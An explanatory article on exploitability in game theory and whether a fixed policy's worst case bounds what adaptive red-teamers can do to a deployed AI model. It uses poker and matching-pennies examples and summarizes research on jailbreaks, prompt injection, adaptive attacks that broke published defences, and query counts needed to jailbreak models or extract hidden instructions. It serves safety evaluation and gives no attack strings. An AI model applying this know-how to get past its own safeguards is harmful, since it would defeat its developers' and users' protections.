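# Exploitability and adaptive red-teaming: whether a fixed policy's worst case bounds a deployed model's

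## Exploitability, repeated games and red-teaming explained

In game theory, the exploitability of a fixed strategy is the amount it loses, on average, to the opponent best suited to beat it. Researchers who build game-playing programs use this measure because it reflects weaknesses that competition results can miss, including those nobody has found. For example, a poker program may win a tournament and still have a weakness that none of the other entrants looked for.

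Developers of AI models face a problem that looks similar. Once a company releases a chatbot, or an agent that reads web pages and runs commands for a user, some people will try to make it misbehave, and they will learn from their failed attempts. Companies try to get ahead of them by attacking their own models, which is called red-teaming. One could view a deployed model as a fixed strategy, its attackers as the opponents, and red-teaming as a way of estimating exploitability. Whether this comparison holds, and in particular whether exploitability limits what a persistent attacker can do to a deployed model, depends on details of both subjects.

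### Games, policies and best responses

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so their payoffs add up to zero. Two-player poker is the usual example, and it also has hidden information. Neither player sees the other's cards, so each has to treat alike all the situations they can't tell apart. A policy, which game theorists also call a strategy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the player can tell apart. The probabilities matter because if a player bets only on good cards, their opponent soon learns what a bet means.

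*Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues) builds the other terms on that definition. Let u(σ, τ) be the average payoff to a player who uses policy σ against an opponent who uses policy τ. The opponent's best response to σ is the τ that minimizes u(σ, τ). It is chosen to counter σ and may do badly against any other policy. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026), a paper on poker programs that adapt to their opponents, points out that a player who best-responds to a mistaken model of the opponent becomes highly exploitable.

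The game value v is the average payoff per match that a player can guarantee, whoever sits opposite. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write it in two equivalent ways:

v = max over σ of min over τ of u(σ, τ) = min over τ of max over σ of u(σ, τ)

The equality means that it makes no difference which of the two players has to commit to a policy first. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies such that neither player can do better by changing theirs alone, and in two-player zero-sum games the equilibrium policies are exactly the ones that guarantee the game value. Exploitability is the shortfall from that guarantee:

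expl(σ) = v − min over τ of u(σ, τ)

An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero, and any other policy has a positive one.

In matching pennies, two players each show a coin at the same moment. One wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and the other's payoffs are the reverse. Suppose the player who wants a mismatch shows heads 60% of the time. Against an opponent who always shows heads, the coins match in 60% of rounds, so the player's average payoff is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. The player averages 0.2 against an opponent who always shows tails and 0 against one who flips a fair coin. No mixture of heads and tails lowers the player's average below −0.2, so that is the worst case. A player who shows heads exactly half the time averages 0 against every opponent, so the game value is 0, and the exploitability of the 60% player is 0 − (−0.2) = 0.2.

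That 0.2 is a property of the policy alone. If the 60% player only ever met opponents who flip fair coins, it would lose nothing on average, but its exploitability would still be 0.2. The best response also requires no foresight, since the opponent who always shows heads knows the 60% probability but not which side will come up next.

The calculation becomes hard in larger games. The obvious method visits every state of the game once, and two-player limit Texas hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, which would take ten years at three billion states per second. Johanson and colleagues found shortcuts that made the exact figure computable for that game, and scored more than three dozen poker strategies. Strategies with a better worst case did not always do better in tournaments, which is a good reason to treat the two as separate measures. No-limit hold'em, with around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, is too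 large for any such method. For that game, Timbers and colleagues train an attacker by trial and error against the fixed policy and see how much it wins. They can do this because fixing one player's policy leaves the other with an ordinary single-learner problem. The trained attacker is an approximate best response, and may win less than the true one would.

### Repeated play, and attackers who learn

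All of this concerns a single match, meaning one complete play of the game. Players who meet many times are in a repeated game, which *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) describes as a sequence of k matches, evaluated by the average payoff over all k. A player has a memoryless policy if they act the same way in every match, whatever happened in earlier ones. The 60% player is memoryless. A stateful system can behave differently in one match because of what happened in another. For such systems, the paper defines a separate measure, soundness, which is the same as exploitability when the policy is fixed. A system that remembers only what happened within the current match, such as a poker player who remembers the betting earlier in the same hand, is not stateful in this sense.

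An opponent can learn from repeated play. A static attacker chooses every move in advance, while an adaptive attacker bases each move on earlier results. Suppose an adaptive attacker who knows nothing about the 60% player uses a crude rule in matching pennies. The attacker shows whichever side the player has shown more often so far, and flips a fair coin when the count is tied. The attacker's expected gain is 0 in the first match, when there are no earlier results to use, and 0.04 in the second and third. By the hundredth match it is about 0.19, because the count favours heads almost every time. Over the first ten matches, the attacker averages 0.06 per match. A static attacker who committed to tails would lose 0.2 per match throughout, with no way to notice.

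Some rules cleverer than counting come with guarantees. *Adaptive game playing using multiplicative weights* (Freund and Schapire, 1999) gives a simple rule and proves that, against any opponent and over a finite number of matches, its average loss comes close to that of the best single fixed strategy. Against the 60% player, the best fixed strategy is to show heads every time, so an attacker who starts out knowing nothing about the player can come close to a best response, given enough matches. The number needed matters a good deal when each match costs money or risks detection.

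### Red-teaming, jailbreaks and prompt injection

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines red-teaming as a systematic process in which dedicated people or teams search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. In AI, this often means searching for inputs that produce undesirable behaviour. The red-teamers can be a few specialists typing at a chatbot, hundreds of entrants in a public competition, or a second AI model that writes attacks continuously.

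Two common types of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) compiled for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a jailbreak as an attack by the model's own user that aims to get round restrictions on its outputs, for instance to make it answer a request it would normally refuse. A prompt injection exploits the way applications combine untrusted text with trusted instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker never interacts with the model directly but controls something it will read, such as a web page or an email. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two attacks by whose intent the attacker works against, which is the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection.

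The usual score is the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that studies use this name for quite different counts. Some make one attempt per task and report the share that worked. Others make many attempts per task and count the task as a success if at least one worked. If a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time, 392 independent attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one success. Both figures describe the same model facing the same attack, so an attack success rate means little unless the reader knows how successes were counted.

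Security researchers also distinguish static from adaptive attackers, for much the same reasons as game theorists do. A static test runs a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence can pass such a test by blocking the list, and that worst-case robustness means robustness against the strongest attacker who knows the defence and has ample computing power. They broke most of twelve published defences that had looked nearly perfect in their original evaluations. An experiment at OpenAI isolates the effect of learning from earlier attempts. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, gave an attacking model a fixed number of queries to a defending model. In one condition the attacker made independent attempts, and in the other it received the outcome of each query before writing the next. With the same number of queries, the attacker that received feedback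 broke a larger share of the tasks at least once, and its lead grew with the number of queries.

### Reading a red-teaming campaign as a game

The two vocabularies fit together easily enough on paper.

| In a game | In an attack on a deployed model |
|---|---|
| The player with the fixed policy | The defender: the model together with its safeguards |
| The opponent | The attacker: whoever tries to make it fail |
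| Policy | The probability of each response to each input the model might receive |
| Match | One attempt, from a fresh start to its outcome, even if it takes a long conversation |
| Hidden information | The defender cannot see the attacker's purpose; the attacker may not see the model's instructions or inner workings |
| Payoff | A score for the outcome, such as −1 for a breach and 0 otherwise |
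| Best response | The strongest possible attacker against this exact system |

Several research groups have modeled red-teaming as a game, mostly to train safer models. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an attacker writes a prompt, a defender replies, and a reward model (a separate model that grades outputs) scores the pair between −1 and 1. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it, so the game is zero-sum. *MAGIC* (2026) treats the encounter as a sequential game in which the attacker moves first and the defender sees the prompt before answering. The paper defines an exchange as safe when the defender's reward is zero or more.

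With the payoffs in the table, a defender's exploitability is the probability that the best possible attacker breaches it on a given attempt, because a defender that nobody could ever breach would average 0, which makes the game value 0. This is an inference from the definitions, and nobody has measured such a number for a large deployed model. The payoffs are also too crude, because a model that refused every request would score perfectly. Liu and colleagues address this by letting the attacker also win by provoking the defender into refusing a harmless request. Their theory gives a bare refusal a reward of zero because it is safe but of low quality. A defender can therefore always secure zero by refusing everything, so the game value is at least zero, though how much higher it is remains unknown.

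Poker researchers can compute exploitability without knowing the game's value by having the two players swap seats after every match, so that the values of the two seats cancel. This method does not work for a deployed model, because the model never takes the attacker's seat. A red team can observe how much the defender loses to a given attacker, but it cannot easily work out how much of that loss a better policy could have avoided. This hardly matters if the payoff counts only breaches. It matters more if the payoff also includes usefulness, because a model may then have to accept some risk of a breach to answer questions at all.

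The mapping depends on several assumptions that could be wrong. One is that each attempt meets the same policy, with no memory of earlier attempts and no repairs in between. Another is that the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss. Wallace and colleagues describe the rewards in their own training as typically asymmetric, because the attacker is rewarded for causing a failure while the defender must resist the attack and also finish the user's original task. A third is that people care about the average over many attempts, which seems doubtful when one breach could do serious damage. Evidence is needed to determine whether real deployments come close enough to these conditions.

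### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Much of the confusion about worst cases comes from conflating the equilibrium baseline, the loss to a best response, and the loss that a particular learning attacker inflicts within k matches. In the matching-pennies example, the baseline is 0 per match, the loss to a best response is 0.2 per match, and the loss to the counting attacker over ten matches is 0.06 per match.

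Exploitability measures a policy's shortfall from the game value, which is the equilibrium baseline. An opponent who plays an equilibrium policy may not expose a weaker player's flaws, because it plays safe and does not specifically try to punish mistakes. The fair-coin flipper, for example, wins nothing on average from the 60% player. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent with a standard learning method to play Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker with a six-card deck. A program close to equilibrium won 0.72 per game from this agent, while exact best responses, one for each seat, won a combined 4.78, or an average of 2.39 per seat.

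Exploitability measures how much a policy loses to a best response. It doesn't account for the attacker's budget or how long it would take to find the winning line. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever sequence of moves with a program that resigns every game. Both are maximally exploitable, even though the first is better at chess. They suggest measuring the difference by how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win. This could be a more useful measure for a deployed model, since a flaw that takes a year to find is a different sort of problem from one that an amateur finds in an afternoon.

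The loss to a particular attacker within k matches depends on the attacker's skill, what the attacker can see, and the size of k, none of which exploitability takes into account. Caen and colleagues measured this loss in a setting where they also knew the exploitability exactly. They trained StratFormer, a neural network that adjusts its play as it watches an opponent, and ran it against twelve fixed opponents in Leduc hold'em, with three trials of 3,000 hands each. StratFormer won 0.839 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a standard betting unit) from the most reckless opponent, whose exploitability was 1.26. It lost 0.165 per hand to another opponent, which called too often and had an exploitability of 0.23. A best response would have profited from that opponent's weakness, but StratFormer did not find it in the hands it had.

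A red-teaming campaign seems to produce a number of this last kind, since it records what particular attackers achieved with particular access in a given number of attempts. Exploitability, by contrast, is defined against the best possible opponent, so no opponent could beat a fixed policy by more in a single match. The open question is how the loss to a best response, which game theorists define for one match, relates to the loss that a learning attacker can inflict on a deployed system over many matches.

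There are three positions on whether a fixed policy's worst case bounds a deployed model's. The first is that the bound holds, because no attacker can average more per match against a fixed, memoryless policy than a best response does, however long they study it. The second is that the bound fails in practice, because deployed systems remember earlier attempts, change over time or contain secrets that repeated probing can uncover. The third is that red-teaming reveals only what its own attackers were able to find, so its results set a lower limit on the worst case and leave the upper limit unknown.

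## The case that the bound holds: a fixed policy has no worse opponent than a best response

An attacker who has studied a memoryless player for years has the same options in the next match as a new attacker. Experience only helps an attacker choose among those options.

### The proof

Suppose a defender with a memoryless policy σ plays k matches against an attacker. Before any given match the attacker has a history, which consists of their own earlier moves, the results, and whatever they saw of the defender's moves. They can use all of it, in any way they like, to decide how to play next. Whatever they decide, it amounts to a rule for playing one match, so it is a strategy in the single-match game. Call it τ′. The defender ignores the history and plays σ as usual, so its expected payoff in this match is u(σ, τ′), and

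u(σ, τ′) ≥ min over τ of u(σ, τ) = v − expl(σ)

This is true after every possible history, so it is also true on average over histories. Adding up the k matches and dividing by k gives

expected average payoff over k matches ≥ v − expl(σ)

The attacker therefore cannot push the defender's expected average more than expl(σ) below the game value, for any k. An attacker who knows a best response and plays it every time reaches this bound exactly, so no tighter bound is possible.

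The proof holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows σ in full. It also covers a group of attackers who share what they learn, with the history being their combined record. Changing tactics during a match doesn't help, because τ′ already specifies a response to everything that might happen in the match. Attackers with other aims are covered too, since they can do no more damage than an attacker trying only to cause damage.

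Šustr and colleagues use the same step in a proof about soundness, their measure for stateful systems. If a fixed strategy loses at most ε to a best response, an adversary gains at most ε in each match and so at most kε over k matches. This is why soundness "collapses" to exploitability for a fixed strategy. Schmid (2021) explains in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that finding the worst case of a stateful program requires analysing all k matches as one game, whose size grows exponentially with k. For a memoryless program, a researcher can instead query the policy in every situation of a single match and compute its exploitability.

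The same conclusion can also be reached through a game that isn't zero-sum. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) studies two players who repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. An appendix proves that a long memory is no advantage against a short-memory opponent. For every long-memory strategy, some short-memory strategy gives that opponent exactly the same score, because from the opponent's side the extra memory is just "a peculiar kind of random number generator". Averaging the long-memory player's choices over the parts of the history that only that player remembers, weighted by how often each occurs, produces the equivalent short-memory strategy.

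Against a memoryless player, the extreme case of a forgetful one, the opponent's whole record averages out to one fixed mixture of moves, and no such mixture does better than a best response. Press and Dyson contrast their result with bridge, where remembering every card played does help, because those cards belong to the deal still in progress, whereas an old match has no bearing on the next one.

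### How far luck can carry an attacker

The proof bounds the expected average, and actual results vary around that average. An attacker who shows heads ten times in a row against the 60% player wins all ten matches about 0.6% of the time, and then averages 1 per match, above the ceiling of 0.2. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard tool for bounding the probability of such deviations, applies to independent results, but an adaptive attacker's results are not independent because each choice depends on what happened before.

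A variant called the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality covers this case, and Narayan (2026), in *Scalar concentration inequalities*, a set of lecture slides, gives it with exact constants. After each match, take the defender's total loss so far, measured from the game value, and subtract the ceiling times the number of matches. Given the history, the expected change in this running total is never positive, because no strategy has an expected gain above the ceiling. Mathematicians call such a sequence a supermartingale. If the payoffs of a match lie within a range of width Δ, then

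probability that the running total reaches t after k matches ≤ exp(−2t² / (kΔ²))

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, solving for t and dividing by k gives the margin for the average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the attacker's realised average exceeds the ceiling by less than

Δ √( ln(1/δ) / 2k )

In matching pennies the payoffs run from −1 to 1, so Δ is 2. At 95% confidence, the margin is 0.77 after ten matches, which is too wide to be useful, but it shrinks to 0.077 after 1,000 and 0.0077 after 100,000. If an attacker averaged 0.35 over 1,000 matches against the 60% player, the inequality would put the chance of doing that well by luck below 1 in 70,000, so it would be more reasonable to suspect that one of the proof's assumptions was false.

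### What the proof assumes

Five assumptions do the work, and matching pennies is simple enough to show how each could fail.

| Assumption | Its role in the proof | How it could fail for the 60% player |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless policy | The attacker faces σ after every history | The player always shows tails after three losses in a row |
| Independent matches | Earlier results carry no information about the next random draw | The player uses a faulty random-number generator, and the attacker works out what comes next |
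| Additive payoffs | The total loss is the sum of the losses in each match | The players agree that whoever first leads by ten wins everything |
| Complete set of attacker moves | The minimum covers everything the attacker can do | The attacker sees the coin reflected in a window before choosing |
| Number of matches fixed in advance | The average is over the same k in every case | The attacker quits while ahead |

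Some of these failures are drastic. An attacker who can predict the random-number generator, or see the reflection, wins 1 per match instead of 0.2, and would also win 1 per match against a perfect 50–50 policy. Under the first-to-lead-by-ten rule, the attacker who always shows heads wins the whole contest about 98% of the time, even though the edge in each match is still only 0.2.

An attacker who quits while ahead can raise their expected average per match above the ceiling. Suppose the attacker shows heads once, stops after a win, and otherwise plays one more match. The expected average is 0.44, more than twice the ceiling. However, the expected total is 0.28 over an expected 1.4 matches, which is exactly 0.2 per match. The ceiling therefore still limits total damage per match played.

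### Learning as the search for a best response

Learning cannot raise an attacker's expected payoff above that of a best response, but an attacker who doesn't know σ needs to learn to get close to it. Suppose a cautious attacker flips a fair coin while counting how often the 60% player shows heads. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that heads make up half or less of n observations is at most exp(−2n × 0.1²). This bound falls to 5% at about 150 matches.

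From then on the attacker shows whichever side is ahead in the count. If the count is right, the attacker gains 0.2 per match, and if it is wrong they lose 0.2. With a 5% chance of error, the expected gain is 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.18 per match. The first 150 matches earned nothing, so the average over 1,000 matches is about 0.15. Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the chance of error, which is actually below 1% after 150 matches, so the real average would be nearer 0.17, still below 0.2.

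Most of this loss comes from waiting for certainty. The counting attacker from the previous section starts acting on its count in the second match, and it falls short of a best response by only 5 units in total, however long play continues. Over 1,000 matches, it wins 195 units on average, and a best response would win 200. The average shortfall per match therefore shrinks as the number of matches grows.

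Smaller weaknesses take much longer to find because the number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the bias. Against a player who shows heads 51% of the time, the cautious attacker would need to observe about 15,000 matches, and would then gain only 0.02 per match. A defender close to equilibrium can therefore lose only a little per match, and an attacker takes a long time to reach even that maximum.

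Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to work out how many queries this learning takes for language models. They treat each reply as leaking I bits about what the attacker wants to learn, and they assume that the randomness in each reply is independent of earlier ones. From this they derive a minimum of log₂(1/ε) / I queries, where ε is the chance of failure the attacker will tolerate. They then attacked seven models with jailbreaks, extraction of hidden instructions, and recovery of text that the researchers had made the model forget.

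Attackers who saw only the model's answers needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw the probabilities it assigned to its words needed about a hundred, and those who saw its full reasoning needed a few dozen. For adaptive attacks, doubling the leaked information roughly halved the number of queries. Attacks that reworded a request without using the replies needed far more queries and gained little or nothing from the extra information. This fits the idea that adaptivity is a way of searching.

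The formula can't be a strict minimum in every case. A reply that revealed the answer to a yes-or-no question would leak one bit and end the search in a single query, but the formula gives a minimum of more than four for a 5% chance of failure. The measured pattern is therefore better evidence than the theorem. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the query counts may not apply to current models.

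### Cepheus

Poker provides the best practical example of the bound. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) describe Cepheus, a program that plays two-player limit Texas hold'em with a fixed policy. They trained it by having a learning algorithm play against itself for 1,579 rounds of updates, which took 68.5 days on a cluster of 4,800 processor cores. They then used the method of Johanson and colleagues to measure the policy's exploitability exactly, and got 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 37 thousandths for the best earlier program.

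Cepheus's exploitability is not zero, so Bowling and colleagues needed a standard for calling the game solved. They imagined someone who plays a best response without mistakes for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, which is about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about five big blinds, and a normally distributed total falls at least 1.64 standard deviations below its expected value one time in twenty. Over 61 million hands, a shortfall of 1.64 standard deviations would cancel an expected profit of about one thousandth of a big blind per hand. Cepheus's exploitability, 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, is just under that threshold, so even a perfect opponent would have slightly more than a one-in-twenty chance of not being ahead after a lifetime of play.

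This claim is about what a person could detect, and an opponent can still profit. The perfect opponent would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds over those 70 years, with a standard deviation of about 39,000, and would end with a loss roughly 6% of the time. A hundred such players could see the profit clearly by pooling their results, but they could not increase the profit per hand, because the same ceiling applies to all of them.

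Cepheus also doesn't rely on secrecy. Bowling and colleagues put it on a website where visitors could play against it and inspect its strategy. Over two years, visitors played more than 3.5 million hands and lost an average of 170 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Among those who had played at least 500 hands, the strongest fifth lost 87 thousandths. Most visitors gave up before finishing a single 100-hand match, so these results are weak evidence about the worst case, and the guarantee comes from the exploitability calculation instead.

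The older programs confirm that a nearly perfect opponent can fail to exploit a large weakness. The University of Alberta's 2009 competition entry, Hyperborean, lost only 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand to Cepheus, slightly less than either of the two 2008 programs that Bowling and colleagues tested. But its exploitability was 441 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 235 and 267 for the 2008 programs.

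Poker suits the proof unusually well because the dealer shuffles between hands, the rules list every legal move, and winnings add up across hands.

### A frozen model with no memory between sessions

Applying the bound to a language model is an inference from the definitions, and no experiment has tested it directly. The most favourable case is a model with frozen weights and safeguards, no memory between sessions, and a known attack surface. The attack surface is known if someone can list every channel through which an attacker can reach the model, including typed messages, files, web pages and tools.

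A model's replies can vary unpredictably even if its policy is fixed. A fixed policy can choose words at random, as long as the probabilities stay the same and each draw is independent. The model can also reason at length before it answers. Schmid counts a game program that searches for its move during play as stateless, provided that earlier matches don't affect the search.

Let p be the probability that the best possible attempt breaches this model, which is the model's exploitability when only breaches count. The bound implies that k attempts produce at most pk breaches on average, no matter who makes them or what they have learned from earlier attempts. If p were 0.1%, a million attempts would produce at most 1,000 breaches on average. That might be tolerable if each breach were only rude language, but not if a single breach would be a disaster.

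Liu and colleagues use a model of red-teaming that fits this description, because the defender's reply depends only on the current prompt. They prove that a defender at equilibrium responds safely to any prompt an attacker can write. Together with the argument above, this guarantee would extend to any number of prompts, however cleverly an attacker chose them. But the theorem covers a trained model only if training has reached an equilibrium.

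The proof also doesn't guarantee that p is small. Cepheus has a low ceiling because its makers used 900 processor-years of computation to lower it, and they then measured the result. Nobody knows the ceiling for a large language model. If even one input reliably causes a breach, p is close to 1 and the bound offers no protection. The only obstacle left is finding that input. Suppose the search takes 1,000 attempts, roughly what Kaneko and Baldwin found for attackers who saw only the answers, and the input works every time afterwards. The attacker's average success rate would be close to zero for the first 1,000 attempts, about 0.5 after 2,000 and 0.99 after 100,000. The model's policy, and therefore its ceiling, would be the same throughout.

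## The case that it fails: systems that remember, change or keep secrets

Many game programs don't store a finished policy but work out what to do in each situation as it comes up. Some also reuse old calculations or adjust to the opponent. Šustr and colleagues argue that exploitability is a poor measure of the worst case for such programs. Researchers had often applied it by recording the program's answer for every situation in a table and computing the table's exploitability, but sometimes the program loses even though the table is flawless.

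### PlayCache

The example in their paper is a game called Coordinated Matching Pennies. The first player chooses heads or tails. A random event, which both players see, then puts the second player in one of two situations, s₁ or s₂, with equal probability. The second player picks heads or tails without knowing the first player's choice. The first player wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ.

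Let p and q be the probabilities that the second player picks heads in s₁ and s₂. An opponent who always chooses heads wins p + q − 1 on average, and an opponent who always chooses tails wins 1 − p − q. The second player's exploitability is therefore the distance between p + q and 1. It is zero for a player who always picks heads in s₁ and always picks tails in s₂.

PlayCache is a program for the second seat that caches its decisions. If the cache is empty, PlayCache picks heads and stores that choice for the current situation. If the cache has an entry for the current situation, PlayCache repeats that choice. If the cache has an entry only for the other situation, PlayCache picks tails and stores that for the current one.

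A researcher who asks PlayCache about s₁ and then s₂ gets heads in s₁ and tails in s₂. Asking in the opposite order gives tails in s₁ and heads in s₂. Both tables have an exploitability of zero. But in its first match PlayCache picks heads in either situation, so an opponent who knows the program can choose heads and win for certain. The program that plays that match therefore has an exploitability of 1. The tables don't show this because the researcher's first question changed the program's state, so the second answer came, in effect, from a different program.

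PlayCache can lose this way only once, because from the second match on it follows one of the two equilibrium tables. Its total expected loss is therefore 1, and its average loss over k matches is 1/k. Other programs never settle on a fixed strategy. Schmid describes one that counts its matches and chooses left in the even ones and right in the odd ones, which no fixed strategy can imitate. If a player of ordinary matching pennies alternates between heads and tails in the same way, they choose heads half the time, which looks like equilibrium play, but an opponent who notices the pattern wins 1 in every match.

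The proof doesn't apply to either example because it relies on the defender ignoring the history. A weaker bound still holds. After any history, a stateful defender has some policy for the next match, and the attacker's expected gain in that match is at most that policy's exploitability. The average loss therefore can't exceed the highest exploitability among all the policies the defender might use. That maximum is 1 for both PlayCache and the alternating player.

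### Soundness and consistency

Šustr and colleagues' measure applies to the program together with its memory. A program is (k, ε)-sound if its expected average payoff against every opponent, over any number of matches from k upward, is at least as good as that of a fixed strategy that loses at most ε to a best response. The definition has two numbers because a program may do badly at first and recover. PlayCache is (1, 1)-sound, since it can lose everything in one match, but it is also (100, 0.01)-sound.

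Soundness is very hard to compute, so the paper also gives three conditions that are easier to reason about. They compare a program's play with equilibrium play.

A program is locally consistent if each of its decisions matches some equilibrium, which can be a different one each time. In games with hidden information, this guarantees nothing. In Coordinated Matching Pennies, one equilibrium is to always pick heads in s₁ and tails in s₂, and another is to flip a fair coin in both. A player who follows the first in s₁ and the second in s₂ has p + q = 1.5 and loses 0.5 per match to an opponent who always chooses heads. In games without hidden information, such as chess, local consistency is enough, provided the equilibria are optimal from every position.

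Global consistency requires more. After any series of matches, it must be possible to find a single equilibrium that agrees with everything the program did. PlayCache satisfies this condition. If the equilibria involved lose at most ε to a best response, the guarantee is

expected average payoff over k matches ≥ u* − ε − |S|Δ / k

where u* is the game value, |S| is the number of situations in which the program may have to act, and Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. The proof rests on the fact that a globally consistent program never revises a decision. An opponent can steer it into a situation it hasn't met before and win up to Δ more than an equilibrium would allow, but the program's play in that situation is then settled for good. The opponent can do this at most |S| times. For PlayCache, with two situations and payoffs of −1 and 1, the formula allows an average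 loss of 4/k, four times the true figure.

A program with strong global consistency follows one equilibrium that was determined before the first match, so its guarantee is u* − ε from the start, just as for a fixed strategy. The poker programs DeepStack and Libratus have this property even though they compute their moves during play, because each new calculation has to agree with the strategy that the earlier ones implied. Computing moves during play therefore doesn't by itself weaken the guarantee. A globally consistent program with no memory between matches is always strongly globally consistent, since nothing from earlier matches could make it switch to a different equilibrium.

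The |S|Δ/k term would give little assurance about a language model. If a model could tell apart only a million situations, and each breach counted as a loss of 1, the formula would allow a breach in every one of the first million attempts. Real models can tell apart far more inputs than that. This is an inference from the formula, and it makes the favorable assumption that the model plays consistently with an equilibrium, which nobody has shown for any large language model.

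### When each part is nearly optimal and the whole is not

Local consistency matters because a published program, Online Outcome Sampling, turned out to be only locally consistent. When it has to act, it analyses the game by random sampling, concentrates the samples on its current situation, and uses the result for that situation only. Lisý, Lanctot and Bowling, who introduced the program in 2015, proved that it converges to an equilibrium as the search time grows. But the searches from s₁ and s₂ may converge to different equilibria.

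Šustr and colleagues emulated this with two biased versions of the sampling algorithm, one for each situation. They set the starting values so that the two versions would tend towards different equilibria, and averaged the results over 30,000 random seeds. After a million iterations, each version's strategy had an exploitability of about 0.001. The program would actually play a combination of the two, taking its choice in s₁ from one version and its choice in s₂ from the other, and this combined strategy had an exploitability of 0.17. They found the same pattern in Kuhn poker, a three-card game.

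They chose the starting values to bring out the conflict, so the 0.17 is evidence that the failure can happen, but not of how often it does. They also reset the program's memory after every match, so the combined strategy is memoryless and the bound from the previous section applies to it, with a ceiling of 0.17. The mistake was to measure the solver's output strategies, which the program never plays as a whole.

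Deployed AI systems also have parts that developers can test separately, such as a model and its filters, or several models that share incoming requests. The experiment suggests that good results for each part would not establish a good result for the combination, but only by analogy, since it covered two very small games.

### Defenders that learn

Some defenders adapt to do better against the opponents they meet. Game theorists judge such learners by their regret, which is what the best single fixed strategy would have earned against the opponent's actual moves minus what the learner earned. If a learner's total regret over k matches is at most R_k, its average payoff is at most R_k/k below the game value. This is because the fixed strategies include an equilibrium strategy, which would have averaged at least the game value.

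Šustr and colleagues give a learner's soundness as R_k/2k, half this figure, which appears to be a mistake. Suppose a matching-pennies player who wants a mismatch shows heads and then tails, and the opponent does the same. The player loses both rounds, an average loss of 1. Showing the same side twice would have broken even, so the regret is 2 over k = 2 rounds, and the average loss equals R_k/k.

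An attacker can use Freund and Schapire's learning rule to approach a best response, and because the rule has low regret, a defender can use it too. *On the Exploitability of FTRL Dynamics* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) examines how much of the regret an opponent who knows the learner's update rule can turn into winnings. It studies a family of learners that includes multiplicative weights, the type of rule Freund and Schapire used.

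An opponent who repeats one strategy can win a total proportional to the number of the learner's inferior actions divided by its learning rate, because the learner takes time to abandon each one. In randomly generated games, an opponent who alternates between strategies can, with high probability, win a total that grows with the learning rate multiplied by the number of matches. Lowering the learning rate therefore makes the learner less vulnerable to switching but more vulnerable to repetition. If the learning rate is one over the square root of the number of matches, a common choice, both totals grow with the square root of the number of matches. A hundred times as many matches would give the opponent about ten times the total winnings, or a tenth as much per match.

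A defender of this kind loses very little per match in the long run, even though it is never guaranteed to be at an equilibrium. However, most of the analysis assumes the defender finds out after every match how each alternative would have done. A company that updates a model every few weeks, using the attacks it happened to notice, has much less information, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

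### Defenders that exploit their opponents

A more ambitious defender builds a model of its opponent and plays a best response to that model. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, tested this approach in two-player limit Texas hold'em. They watched seven poker programs play, typically for five million hands each, and computed an approximate best response to each one. The response to a weak program called A60 won 2.17 small bets per hand against it. But it lost to all seven other programs in the test, by between 0.305 and 0.701 small bets per hand, compared with 0.75 for a player who folds every hand.

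Their remedy, the restricted Nash response, is the solution to a modified game in which the opponent has to follow the model with some probability, say 75%, and can otherwise play freely. It exploits the model while guarding against an opponent who departs from it. They prove that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability does better against the model, so adjusting the probability gives the best available tradeoff between exploiting the model and being exploitable. The restricted response to A60 won 582 thousandths per hand from it, about a quarter as much as before, and its worst result against the other programs was a loss of 45.

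Other researchers ask for a stricter guarantee. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Jeary and Turrini (2023) describe safe opponent exploitation as trying to profit from an opponent's mistakes while still securing at least the game value in expectation. An adaptive program without this safeguard may look safe in tests that don't challenge it. Against an equilibrium opponent, the adaptive poker program StratFormer did only 0.05 big blinds per hand worse than an equilibrium strategy did. Caen and colleagues, who developed StratFormer, describe this as near-equilibrium safety, but a test against an equilibrium opponent reveals little about the program's worst case.

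The main danger is an opponent that deliberately misleads the defender. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, built one for Leduc hold'em. It first plays with an obvious weakness, waits until the defender has changed its strategy to exploit that weakness, and then plays a best response to the new strategy. An adaptive defender with no safeguard lost an average of 1.25 chips per hand, and more than 3 chips on some hands. If it had never adapted, it would have lost nothing on average.

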